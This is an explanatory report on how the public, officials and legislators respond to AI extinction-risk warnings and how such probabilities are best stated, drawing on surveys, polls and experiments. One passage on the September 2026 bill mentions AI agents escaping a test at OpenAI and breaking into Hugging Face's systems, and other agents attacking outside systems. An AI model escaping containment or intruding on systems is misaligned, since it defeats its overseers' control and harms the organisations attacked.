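In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and for a petition on responsible AI, but they don't report those results in the main text. Other researchers have measured policy views more directly, usually with messages that covered much more than extinction.

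In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a one-sentence "Pandora's box" message warned that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Among people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no message. A larger difference would have been surprising, because the message was so short and people had already heard about the subject.

A longer text had a larger effect. A survey experiment in May 2024 gave 3,165 Americans a brief definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, and others read one on its risks. On seven-point scales, the risk article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, and the benefit article raised it by 0.24. The risk article also made people rate federal regulation as more important, but only by 0.21 points. The benefit article had no clear effect on views of regulation.

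These results don't isolate the effect of an extinction warning on support for regulation, because the article about risks also described surveillance, serious errors by AI systems and students who never learn to write. Any of these could have changed readers' minds. The comparison with the control group is also flawed, because the researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and people in the control group had no article to read. The analysis included 1,330 people in the control group and 829 and 877 in the two groups assigned an article. If the groups started out equal in size, more than a third of the people assigned an article are missing from the analysis, and those who remained may have been more patient or more interested in AI.

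Messages about subjects other than extinction also affect views on regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidies to adopt it.

Surveys show that people who see AI as dangerous want more regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in American data from 2023 that perceived risk predicted support for slowing AI development and for banning some systems. In a survey reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage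 points more often than proposals that put innovation first, and the preference was stronger among those who considered AI risky.

A message that raises perceived risk may not raise support for regulation by a similar amount. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions. Distrust of the companies could make people both see more danger in AI and want more regulation. If so, a frightening article might make readers see more danger without making them want more regulation.

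### When messages compete

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion about extinction warnings. They want stronger policies against AI risks, including extinction, and were looking for messages that would get people to demand such policies.

A survey conducted over two days in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling. Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A message scores well if people choose it as the most compelling more often than as the least compelling.

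Of the six themes, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

MaxDiff is good at finding differences between messages because people can't call all of them compelling. For the same reason, it can't show whether any message works. Suppose 12 of every 100 people would sign a petition after reading about jobs, 10 would after reading about extinction, and 2 would after reading nothing. The extinction message would increase signatures fivefold, but people could still choose the jobs message over it nearly every time. The extinction message could also rank last if none of the messages had any effect. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include a group that read no message, so their results are compatible with either possibility.

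People are also poor judges of what will make them act. In focus groups, participants cared a great deal about losing their jobs to AI, but they rarely thought of it as a political issue and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Job loss, the theme that scored best, might therefore lead people to retrain rather than contact their representatives.

Each theme had only three messages, so a single badly written one can also shift the theme's score. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, considerably lowered the mental health average. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst equally often.

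Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why extinction messages performed poorly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond best to information that relates to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge having no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to messages about AI. The first explanation also rests on terror management theory, which holds that people defend their existing beliefs when reminded of death. That theory has a mixed record. Richard Klein and colleagues (2022) failed to reproduce one of its classic results in a project with 21 laboratories.

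The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about a nuclear war, is an awkward case for the argument because Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that mobilized the public. They reply that viewers in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War, whereas AI has no such precedent. The distinction is reasonable, but it implies that a warning of catastrophe can work once people can picture the catastrophe.

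They also point to Google searches for "AI extinction", which stayed very low between 2021 and September 2025, even after prominent warnings and an international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. A year later, though, Jacob Coxon's resignation post went viral, which shows that extinction warnings can attract attention. It doesn't show whether that attention turned into lasting pressure for regulation.

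### An evening at Harvard

A much longer message can change people's estimates by more, at least briefly. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments. The event took about an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience answered the same questions before and afterward.

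About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They gave the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 kept the same answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose among seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range (40% to 60%) to the middle of the next.

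The people who knew least beforehand changed most:

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject. The result for experts means little because it comes from two people who lowered their answers. The rest of the pattern is plausible, since newcomers were hearing more of the arguments for the first time.

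People who choose to spend an evening on a book with this title aren't typical of the public. Before the talk, their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though that question did not assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. The survey had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker is also one of the study's two authors. The survey does not show whether the change lasted a week.

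Kestin and Soares also asked the audience whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the wording of the Center for AI Safety's statement. Agreement had little room to rise and went from 93% to 96%, while strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. By comparison, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024.

### The experiment that is missing

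None of these studies varied the probability of extinction. No published experiment appears to have told different groups that AI has a 1%, 10% or 50% chance of killing everyone and then compared their worry or support for policy. So nobody knows whether Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" affected the public differently than "AI could kill all humans" would have without a number. Studies of other dangers suggest that people might react in much the same way to any of these probabilities, but applying that finding to AI is still a guess.

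In the survey of AI experts described earlier, Field varied the argument by randomly assigning each participant one of four readings: an explanation by the AI researcher Stuart Russell of why AI might not do what people want, a broader warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. The readings also differ in author, style and subject. The survey had 111 participants, so only about 28 can have read each one, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

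The closest test of messages about expert agreement concerned AI's benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus raised support for AI that serves socially good purposes. A similar message about extinction would be harder to write truthfully because AI researchers disagree widely about the risk.

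There is a little evidence on how timing affects perceived risk. Choi (2023) found that people saw more risk in AI when a text placed its effects in the near future instead of the distant future, while the benefits they saw did not change. Choi studied the effects of AI more generally, but if the finding also holds for extinction, Coxon's "end of the decade" would alarm people more than a warning about 2100.

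### Polls before and after September 2026

Polls from before and after the Anthropic researchers' posts in September 2026 are an imperfect substitute for such an experiment. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results of a Public First poll about the risk, which surveyed 2,064 adults for *Politico* from September 13 to 15, 2026, within a week of the posts. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on September 30.

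The three polls asked about different things, so their headline results could have risen from 53% to 63% to 73% without anyone changing their mind. SmarterArticles nevertheless compares the first two and concludes that belief in the danger "rose on cue". The last column of the table shows how someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might answer each poll.

| Poll | What it measured | Answers counted | Result | Someone who says 5% |
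|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | "Very" or "somewhat" likely | 53% | "Not very likely", so not counted |
| Public First, September 2026 | How large the risk is | "Almost certain", "significant" or "moderate" | 63% | "Moderate", so counted |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern about a threat to human survival | "Very" or "somewhat" concerned | 73% | "Somewhat concerned", so counted |

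These polls also don't show that the warnings had no effect. Opinion may well have shifted in September, but the polls can't measure by how much.

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research published another poll on October 8, but *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents it as a poll about the pace of AI and the government's priorities. It found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. People could answer "too fast" because they fear extinction, worry about losing their jobs to AI or object to a data center being built near their home.

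YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides a fairer comparison, using similar questions asked in 2023 and September 2026. Concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The polls are three years apart, so the posts by the Anthropic researchers can't explain the whole rise among liberals. The difference between the groups also suggests that politics affects how people receive such warnings. President Trump's dismissal of the fears may have kept concern among conservatives from rising.

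Answers to policy polls also depend on the choices offered. In the Public First poll, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause, while 31% wanted development to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. The two results are compatible if many people who prefer a slowdown chose a pause when the alternative was to continue.

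In these polls, too, belief in the danger and support for policy don't always go together. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 48% wanted a pause, at least 15% saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% supported the standards without that concern.

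### Agreeing when asked

Poll questions about extinction raise the idea with people who may not have thought about it for months. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, measures how many Americans think of AI without being prompted. It asks them to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and counts answers such as "robots" and "computers" as well as "AI". The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

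Each survey had about 300 people, so the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% could not. Even the latest figure is less than half of the 53% who told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. The questions again differ, because here people have to name three causes of extinction. Someone who considers AI dangerous may leave it out because they think three other threats are worse, and someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible still has to name three.

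The Observatory also asked for probabilities and found that many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they did not otherwise seem to see AI as an existential risk. Respondents tend to answer the questions they are given, and some form an opinion about human extinction only when asked for one.

The Observatory's question still mentions extinction, so it doesn't measure how AI ranks against ordinary concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey in which about 10,000 people in the US and four European countries ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI when polls, including that one, ask about it directly.

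SmarterArticles adds that AI was missing from the 16 national worries in a March 2026 Gallup poll. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gallup chose the list and respondents could not add to it. The article also notes that only about 300 people joined a February 2026 march in London, which its organizers called the largest AI safety protest so far. It questions how much a belief in possible extinction means if so few people act on it.

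Many people who say in surveys that AI could cause a disaster may do little about it because they don't really believe it. But people who sincerely believe it may also do little. Someone may think there is a 5% chance of disaster in their lifetime, see nothing they could do about it and worry about the rent instead. That person might still vote for a candidate who promised to regulate AI, while someone who didn't really believe in the risk might forget about it as soon as the survey ended. A poll that asks only whether people are concerned would count them both the same way.

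AI's place among public priorities may also have changed since the 2025 survey. The Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centers had become prominent in major political races by October 2026. That could make AI a bigger issue for voters without making extinction an issue.

### Why the two camps can both be right

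Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that extinction warnings raise concern without reducing other worries. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that such warnings fail to mobilize people. The underlying findings don't conflict, because the two teams measured different things. Hoes and Gilardi had people rate each danger separately on a ten-point scale, so they could rate extinction higher without rating job losses lower, and compared readers with a group that had read nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues had people choose the most compelling of four messages, which measures only how a warning compares with the other three.

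The AP-NORC poll shows how much this matters. About 8 in 10 adults told the pollsters that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. When people could rate both goals highly, control of AI did as well as jobs. In the message test, where they had to choose, jobs came first and existential risk came last. (Keeping AI under human control is a broader goal than preventing extinction, so the comparison isn't exact.)

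The forced choice is the more relevant test for a campaigner who can fit only one message on a leaflet, and it favors jobs. But the campaigner also needs to know which policies people will demand after reading it. Someone who fears for their job may want retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which would make a superintelligent AI safer. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over present harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that it could instead lead only to age limits for chatbots. Their experiment did not test which policies each message led people to support.

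The ratings matter more for deciding whether it is irresponsible to talk about extinction at all. They give little reason to fear that such talk makes the public indifferent to bias or misinformation. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on Hoes and Gilardi's paper, goes further and argues that one worry about AI usually adds to another. The first experiment supports this. Extinction headlines also raised ratings of how capable AI is of causing immediate harm, but the increase was smaller and less certain when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test.

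Neither team has shown that a message changed what people did. The message test measured what people said they found compelling, and the headline experiments measured what participants thought AI could do. The FrameWorks Institute, which focuses more on present harms, advises communicators to move away from narratives of inevitable harm, but that advice might not reduce the risk of extinction.

Surveys of the public can't test another version of the distraction argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, points out that extinction warnings could still divert research money, expertise or regulators' attention, even if individual readers keep worrying about AI's other harms. For example, a committee that devotes its only hearing of the month to superintelligence can't use it to examine biased hiring software. According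 to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords similarly said that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also casts doubt on this version of the argument, which assumes that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did attract investment, that wouldn't show that the investment kept anyone from dealing with present harms. To settle the matter, researchers would have to examine budgets, hearing schedules and regulators' workloads, not just survey newspaper readers.

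## Do officials and legislators judge such numbers differently?

Officials deal with uncertain estimates more often than most newspaper readers do, so the wording of an estimate might affect them less. No published experiment appears to have tested this with estimates of AI extinction risk. Researchers have instead tested officials on subjects such as hostage rescues and epidemics, and legislators on other messages about AI.

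### A hostage rescue in words and percentages

The closest experiment tested the common objection that percentages make guesses look scientific and so encourage leaders to act on weak evidence. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, recruited 407 national security officials studying at two advanced military colleges. Most were American officers around the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

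In one scenario, ISIS was holding three American aid workers in Syria. Some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound, that a special forces raid was "very likely" to get them out alive if they were there, and that the raid was "unlikely" to harm civilians. Others read 65%, 80% and 35% in place of these phrases. All of them rated their support for the raid, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

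Among the 199 officials who saw only this scenario, average support for the raid was 5.33 when probabilities were given in words and 4.52 when they were given as percentages. Average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. Percentages therefore made these officials more cautious, contrary to the objection.

The other 208 officials judged three scenarios whose odds ranged from favorable to unfavorable. Friedman and his colleagues gave the same scenarios to 1,458 people recruited online. The table shows how much average support changed when numbers replaced words.

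| Proposed action | Officials | People recruited online |
|---|---|---|
| Hostage rescue | −0.32 | −0.74 |
| Drone strike | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Aid to local security forces | +0.09 | −0.26 |
| All three | −0.10 | −0.45 |

None of the changes among officials in this table is statistically significant. The margin of error for their overall change is about 0.3 points, so numbers probably affected them less than they affected the online group. But the officials' experience made little difference in the version of the rescue with a 65% chance of finding the hostages, where support fell by 0.92 points among officials and 0.98 points in the online group.

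It is unclear why the numbers made people cautious. They may have prompted more careful thought, or the words may have suggested better odds. Friedman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically took "unlikely" to mean 16%, while the numerical version gave a 35% chance of harming civilians. Officials who read "unlikely" may have pictured a much safer raid. It is less plausible that the numbers confused people, because those who read them were slightly more confident in their choices, though that difference could be due to chance.

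If the result carried over to AI, its effect on policy would depend on the decision. Officials deciding whether to approve a powerful new model might become more inclined to delay it. The same caution could lead officials considering a pause in AI development to wait for more evidence before imposing one. However, the rescue scenario used probabilities of 35% or more, much higher than most estimates of extinction risk.

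Using numbers had a clearer disadvantage when officials made their own estimates. In a second experiment, the 208 officials estimated the chances that various statements were true, for example that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages gave extreme answers more often than those who chose among seven phrases, and their errors were 14% larger by a standard measure of accuracy. The least accurate participants accounted for most of the difference. Politicians asked for their own P(doom), as Lina Khan was, may therefore give a number more extreme than their knowledge justifies.

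A little training might help officials judge such numbers. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments, though he did not ask about extinction.

### Politicians and the disease problem

Elected politicians seem no better than other people at resisting framing. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision problems to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of people outside politics. The politicians were at least as prone to common decision errors. Describing outcomes as gains or losses strongly affected their willingness to take risks, as it did in Tversky and Kahneman's problem, which describes the same outcome as either 200 people saved or 400 people dying.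 The politicians were also more inclined than other people to keep a policy when the question presented it as the existing one.

This preference for existing policy could affect legislators' judgments about AI as much as the wording of a probability does. Some who voted against a bill to pause AI development might vote to renew a pause already in place, even if their estimate of the risk had not changed.

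Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren’t Better Decision Makers* (2014) describes a conference paper with a similar result: politicians did no better than anyone else on the disease problem. Research on politicians' judgment in general is less consistent. *In a league of their own*, which compares Dutch local politicians with students, notes that some studies find no gap between politicians and the public, some find mostly differences, and others fall in between.

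None of these studies isolates the effect of experience. People who run for office may already be more confident or more willing to take risks than their neighbors, and politicians also differ from students in age. Testing legislators when they first take office and again ten years later would be more informative. Still, the existing results make it unsafe to assume that a framing effect found among voters will disappear among legislators.

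### What made legislators click

The largest experiment on how legislators respond to messages about AI measured their attention. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff report that they worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the US. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and some only introduced the think tank. Some emails also stressed economic and technological competition, while others stressed ethics.

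One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error, and another about competition between the US and China. The Schiffs counted who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar on AI. Compared with the plain introduction, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Messages about competition drew as much engagement as messages about ethics.

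These increases are relative, so if 10% of offices had responded to the introduction, 12.8% would have responded to expert information and 13.4% to a story. A click is a small commitment, and in many offices a staff member may have read the email. The experiment can't show whether a story changed anyone's mind about AI or their vote.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) concludes that advocates shouldn't underestimate stories. This is a fair conclusion about getting attention. But Schiff and Schiff did not send any legislator an estimate of extinction risk, so we don't know whether "more than 10%" would have drawn more clicks than the story of Robert Williams's arrest. A story about extinction would also have to be hypothetical, unlike Williams's arrest.

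Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, as did states that had not yet passed laws on AI. A warning sent to every legislator may therefore miss those with the least staff support, who most need information.

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Among respondents, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Officials who know little about a subject may rely more on whatever number or phrase an adviser gives them, although the survey did not test this.

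Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%.

Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the possible causes of the change between the two surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the surveys, and AI became a far more prominent subject. The Center for AI Safety also released its statement warning of extinction while the second survey was under way. Most officials expected more familiar dangers than extinction, such as increased surveillance (83%), misinformation (69%) and political polarization (59%).

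### Advisers, blame and voters

These experiments and surveys asked people to answer alone and without consequences. Officials usually have to justify their decisions to someone, but this doesn't always make them more careful. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability and found that people think more self-critically when they expect to explain their reasoning to an audience whose views they don't know. When they know the audience's views, they tend to move toward them, and legislators usually know what their party's leaders think about AI.

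Advisers can also change an estimate before it reaches the person who decides. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and agreed that it had about a 30% chance of success. As Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount, the Chiefs' written report to President Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". David Gray, the general who wrote the report, expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable and approved the invasion, which failed within three days.

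An AI estimate could change in a similar way. A senator's aide who reads that a researcher puts extinction at "more than 10%" might write that "some experts see a serious risk", and the senator would never see the number. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) uses field experiments in legislatures to study how staff briefings, signals from colleagues and group discussions affect legislators' positions. An experiment in which each politician reads a carefully worded percentage leaves out all of these steps.

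Officials also have to consider what happens to them if they are wrong. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an army base, the head of the US Centers for Disease Control, David Sencer, warned of a "strong possibility" of a widespread epidemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, some of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysis, and Sencer lost his job. He would probably also have lost it if he had said nothing and the epidemic had come.

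Extinction makes this choice even more lopsided. Suppose the risk over a decade is 10% and an official persuades the government to restrict AI. Even if the restrictions did nothing, humanity would still have a 90% chance of surviving the decade, and critics could then call the warning a false alarm. If the official ignored the risk and everyone died, nobody would be left to blame them. Fear of blame therefore gives officials little reason to act on extinction itself, though they could still be blamed for ignoring warnings of a smaller disaster.

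Giving a number might offer officials some protection. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, argues that explicit probabilities in foreign policy can be politically defensible, despite widespread skepticism. An official who said "10%" can point out that the forecast included a 90% chance of no catastrophe, which an official who said only "a serious threat" cannot do.

Elected officials also pay attention to other numbers. Poliscidata summarizes a field experiment in which politicians showed the most interest in reports that emphasized statistics or public opinion, and less in those that emphasized news coverage or what rival parties were doing. When a legislator decides whether to spend time on AI, a poll in which 73% of voters are concerned about human survival may matter more than a researcher's 10% estimate.

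CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators respond to national politicians and to people in their own states, especially politically engaged partisans. Republican and Democratic legislators could therefore respond differently to the same warning, even if its wording affected their private estimates in the same way. Early AI policymaking in the US had appeared bipartisan, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025).

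### When politicians quote extinction warnings

At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a 2015 blog post to its author, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest fear.

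The word "probably" was also easy to misread. It described how likely AI was to be the greatest threat, not how likely AI was to end humanity. Someone who put the total risk of extinction at 1% could have written the same sentence. That September, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a license to develop the most advanced AI, but Congress did not enact the proposal. It is hard to credit the proposal to the sentence Blumenthal quoted, since he had said he was most worried about jobs.

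Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the Center for AI Safety's statement to the European Parliament in September 2023. The EU adopted its AI Act the following year, but the Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, two years before the statement was published.

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the same sentence in a speech on October 26, 2023. He placed losing control of AI among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and told people not to lose sleep over it. He also announced a government institute for testing AI, and a week later he hosted an international summit on AI safety. His government had announced the summit in June, so the speech explained a policy already in progress. The original statement could have influenced the policy earlier, but the speech is not evidence that it did.

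Neither leader gave a percentage. In September 2026, legislators had one in Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%," and they responded much faster. Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16, with Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). On September 23, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules.

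Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of AI companies supported it. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" on the current path. This is a stronger claim about probability than Hubinger's, but it covers a broader outcome and has no deadline.

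Hubinger's number was not the only possible cause of the bill. Weeks before his post, AI agents had escaped from a test at OpenAI and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) connects the break-in to fears that companies can't control what they build. BNN Bloomberg also mentions other cases of agents attacking outside systems and other researchers resigning. Sanders had called for a halt to new data centers in December 2025, so he already favored restrictions on AI before the estimate.

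The election was another possible cause. Many Democrats told Solender that they would take up AI in 2027 if they won control of the House or Senate, and Representative Joe Morelle said Republicans "should be ashamed" of having done nothing. With the election weeks away, Democrats had a reason to raise a subject on which the government looked idle, regardless of the estimated probability of catastrophe.

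The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reported that Pentagon officials dismissed the same warnings, which wording also can't explain. The officials and the members of Congress had different responsibilities and political loyalties, and probably different prior opinions about AI.

Measuring the effect of Hubinger's wording would require knowing what Congress would have done if he had written "1 in 10", "a serious risk" or nothing at all, which no one can observe. Looking only for cases in which a warning led to a bill also makes warnings seem more effective than they are, because it leaves out the ones officials ignored. The text of the bill doesn't help either, because its definition of superintelligence contains no probability threshold for extinction. The bill would ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability or are capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction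 or disempowerment, and a legislator could support that ban whether they put the risk of extinction at 1% or 50%.

Officials kept hearing probabilities that autumn, but for different events. On September 30, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives about a 50% chance that companies will automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. A senator who remembered only "50%" and "2028" could easily repeat the estimate as a forecast of catastrophe.

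Five days later, former insiders critical of the AI companies told the New York City Council that it was "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%, that humanity would lose control of AI. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't tell the council how big the risk was. Some council members may have taken the lack of an estimate as a sign that the companies had something to hide, and others as an honest admission that nobody knows.

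## Which ways of stating AI extinction risk are accurate, and which mislead?

A statement about AI extinction risk can match its source and still mislead readers. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts' median estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, but a quarter of them gave 0.25% or less and another quarter gave 12% or more. A journalist who wrote "AI experts put the risk at 3%" would be reporting the median correctly, but many readers would wrongly conclude that the experts roughly agreed.

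Nobody knows the true risk, so readers have a correct belief about an estimate if they understand what event it covers, whose estimate it is and how much evidence supports it. An editor could test a sentence by asking a few people to explain it. Some critics think any sentence with a number would fail this test, because a percentage suggests evidence that doesn't exist.

### The case against giving numbers

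In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasters have no good way to justify these estimates to a skeptic. They consider justifications based on past cases, theory and the forecaster's record.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. No past event closely resembles extinction through AI, so any estimate based on past cases depends on which comparisons the forecaster chooses. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) uses several comparisons and gives chances of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas Groff saw this as a reason for concern that doesn't rely on speculation. But the highest estimate is almost 1,700 times the lowest, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that past cases can't determine the probability.

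Scientists can estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts larger than any they have observed, because they have data on thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as they get larger. There is no comparable theory of how AI systems, companies and governments will behave.

A forecaster with no data or theory might still point to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record wouldn't reveal a habit of overestimating rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for a common scoring rule to show clearly that the first forecaster is more accurate.

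This exaggerates the difficulty, because it averages the scores of all the forecasts instead of only those for rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events whose true probability is 1 in a million. If 1% were correct, about five of the events should happen, and the probability that none would is less than 1%. So 500 forecasts would almost certainly reveal the error. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument when they doubt that skill at forecasting other events carries over to extinction.

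They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that make such forecasts. Less convincingly, they argue that scoring rules inflate estimates by rewarding forecasters who are unsure of a probability for reporting the mean of the values they consider possible, when the median might better express what they believe. For someone who finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally plausible, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 3.4%. But if those three values really are equally plausible, the probability of the event is about 3.4%, so reporting the mean doesn't exaggerate the risk.

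Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument is about legitimacy. A government that stops a company from releasing an AI model burdens the company and its users, and it owes them a reason they can examine, which a survey median alone doesn't provide. This is a good objection to a law that rests only on a number, but it doesn't show that leaving AI unrestricted is neutral. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a judgment about probabilities. A commenter on their essay replied that they can't be confident of this if the risk is as uncertain as they say.

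In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), a software engineer, accepts that technical people can use numerical estimates of AI existential risk to compare their beliefs. But Gold argues that when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says "10%", journalists and other outsiders assume that an expert has worked it out from evidence. Gold would prefer that researchers explain how things could go wrong and leave out the number.

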